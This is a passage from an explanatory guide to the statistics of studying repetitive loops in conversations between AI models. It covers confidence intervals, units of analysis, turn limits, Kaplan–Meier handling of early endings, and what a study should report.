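0.40 − 0.22 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 100) = 0.18 ± 0.126

The task lowers the rate by 18 points, with an interval from about 5 to 31. The task very likely helps, but the benefit could be small. With 50 conversations per condition and the same percentages, the interval would start very close to zero.

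The unit of analysis is the conversation, because each one is a fresh start. Turn 25 is in a loop largely because turn 24 was, so a longer loop is not new evidence. Each condition has 3,000 turns. Suppose every loop fills the last 15 turns of its conversation, so that 600 turns (20%) are in loops in the open condition and 330 (11%) in the other. If we treat the turns as independent, the interval for this 9-point difference is about 7 to 11 points. If we use one figure per conversation, the interval is about 3 to 15 points.

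Each prompt wording needs a separate check. If the researcher ran 20 conversations per wording in each condition, one of five wordings might produce 20 loops in the open condition and 2 with the task, while the other four together produce 20 loops in each condition. The totals would still be 40 and 22, but the task would have reduced loops with only one of the five wordings.

The researcher must set the turn limit beforehand and use the same one in both conditions. A model with a 1.7% chance of entering a loop at each turn will do so in about 40% of 30-turn conversations and 23% of 15-turn ones. Different limits could therefore produce nearly the whole result even if the task had no effect. A researcher who chose the limit after reading the transcripts could pick the turn at which the two conditions differed most.

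Some conversations end early, for instance because they fill the context window. Kim and colleagues handled these with the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the risk of looping at each stage only from the conversations still going. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations loop by turn 10, another 40 then end without looping, and 10 of the remaining 50 loop by turn 20. The estimated share without a loop is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so an estimated 28% loop by turn 20, compared with 20% in the raw count.

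This assumes that the conversations that ended early would have had the same risk of looping as the others if they had continued. That is reasonable when a technical limit ends a run, but doubtful when the models end it themselves, because they may do so when they have run out of things to say, which is also when loops tend to start. Making all 200 conversations run to turn 30 avoids the problem, but the result then applies only to models that can't end a conversation.

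### What to report

Anyone who wants to check or repeat such a study needs the following:

- The exact system prompts and seed prompts, in every wording. Readers of the February survey couldn't tell which system prompt the Claude Opus 4.5 runs had used.
- The message format, including how the script labels each speaker's history and whether it forwards private reasoning. The labels alone can cause echoing.
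- The model versions, with the dates of the runs, because developers can update a model without changing its name.
- The sampling settings. In Pipis and colleagues' tests, one small model looped in 30% of its answers when it always took the most likely token, and hardly ever at high temperatures. Settings that penalise or block repeated words, which *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes, also change how often a model loops.
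- The stopping rule. For their main dataset, Luo and Laban used a detector that ended a conversation once the speakers thanked each other or said goodbye. A study with that rule will find few farewell loops.
- All the transcripts, in a form that keeps the messages separate from the formatting.
- Every exclusion, with the reason and the number of conversations in each condition. The echoing study's rates, for example, don't cover customers who walked away.
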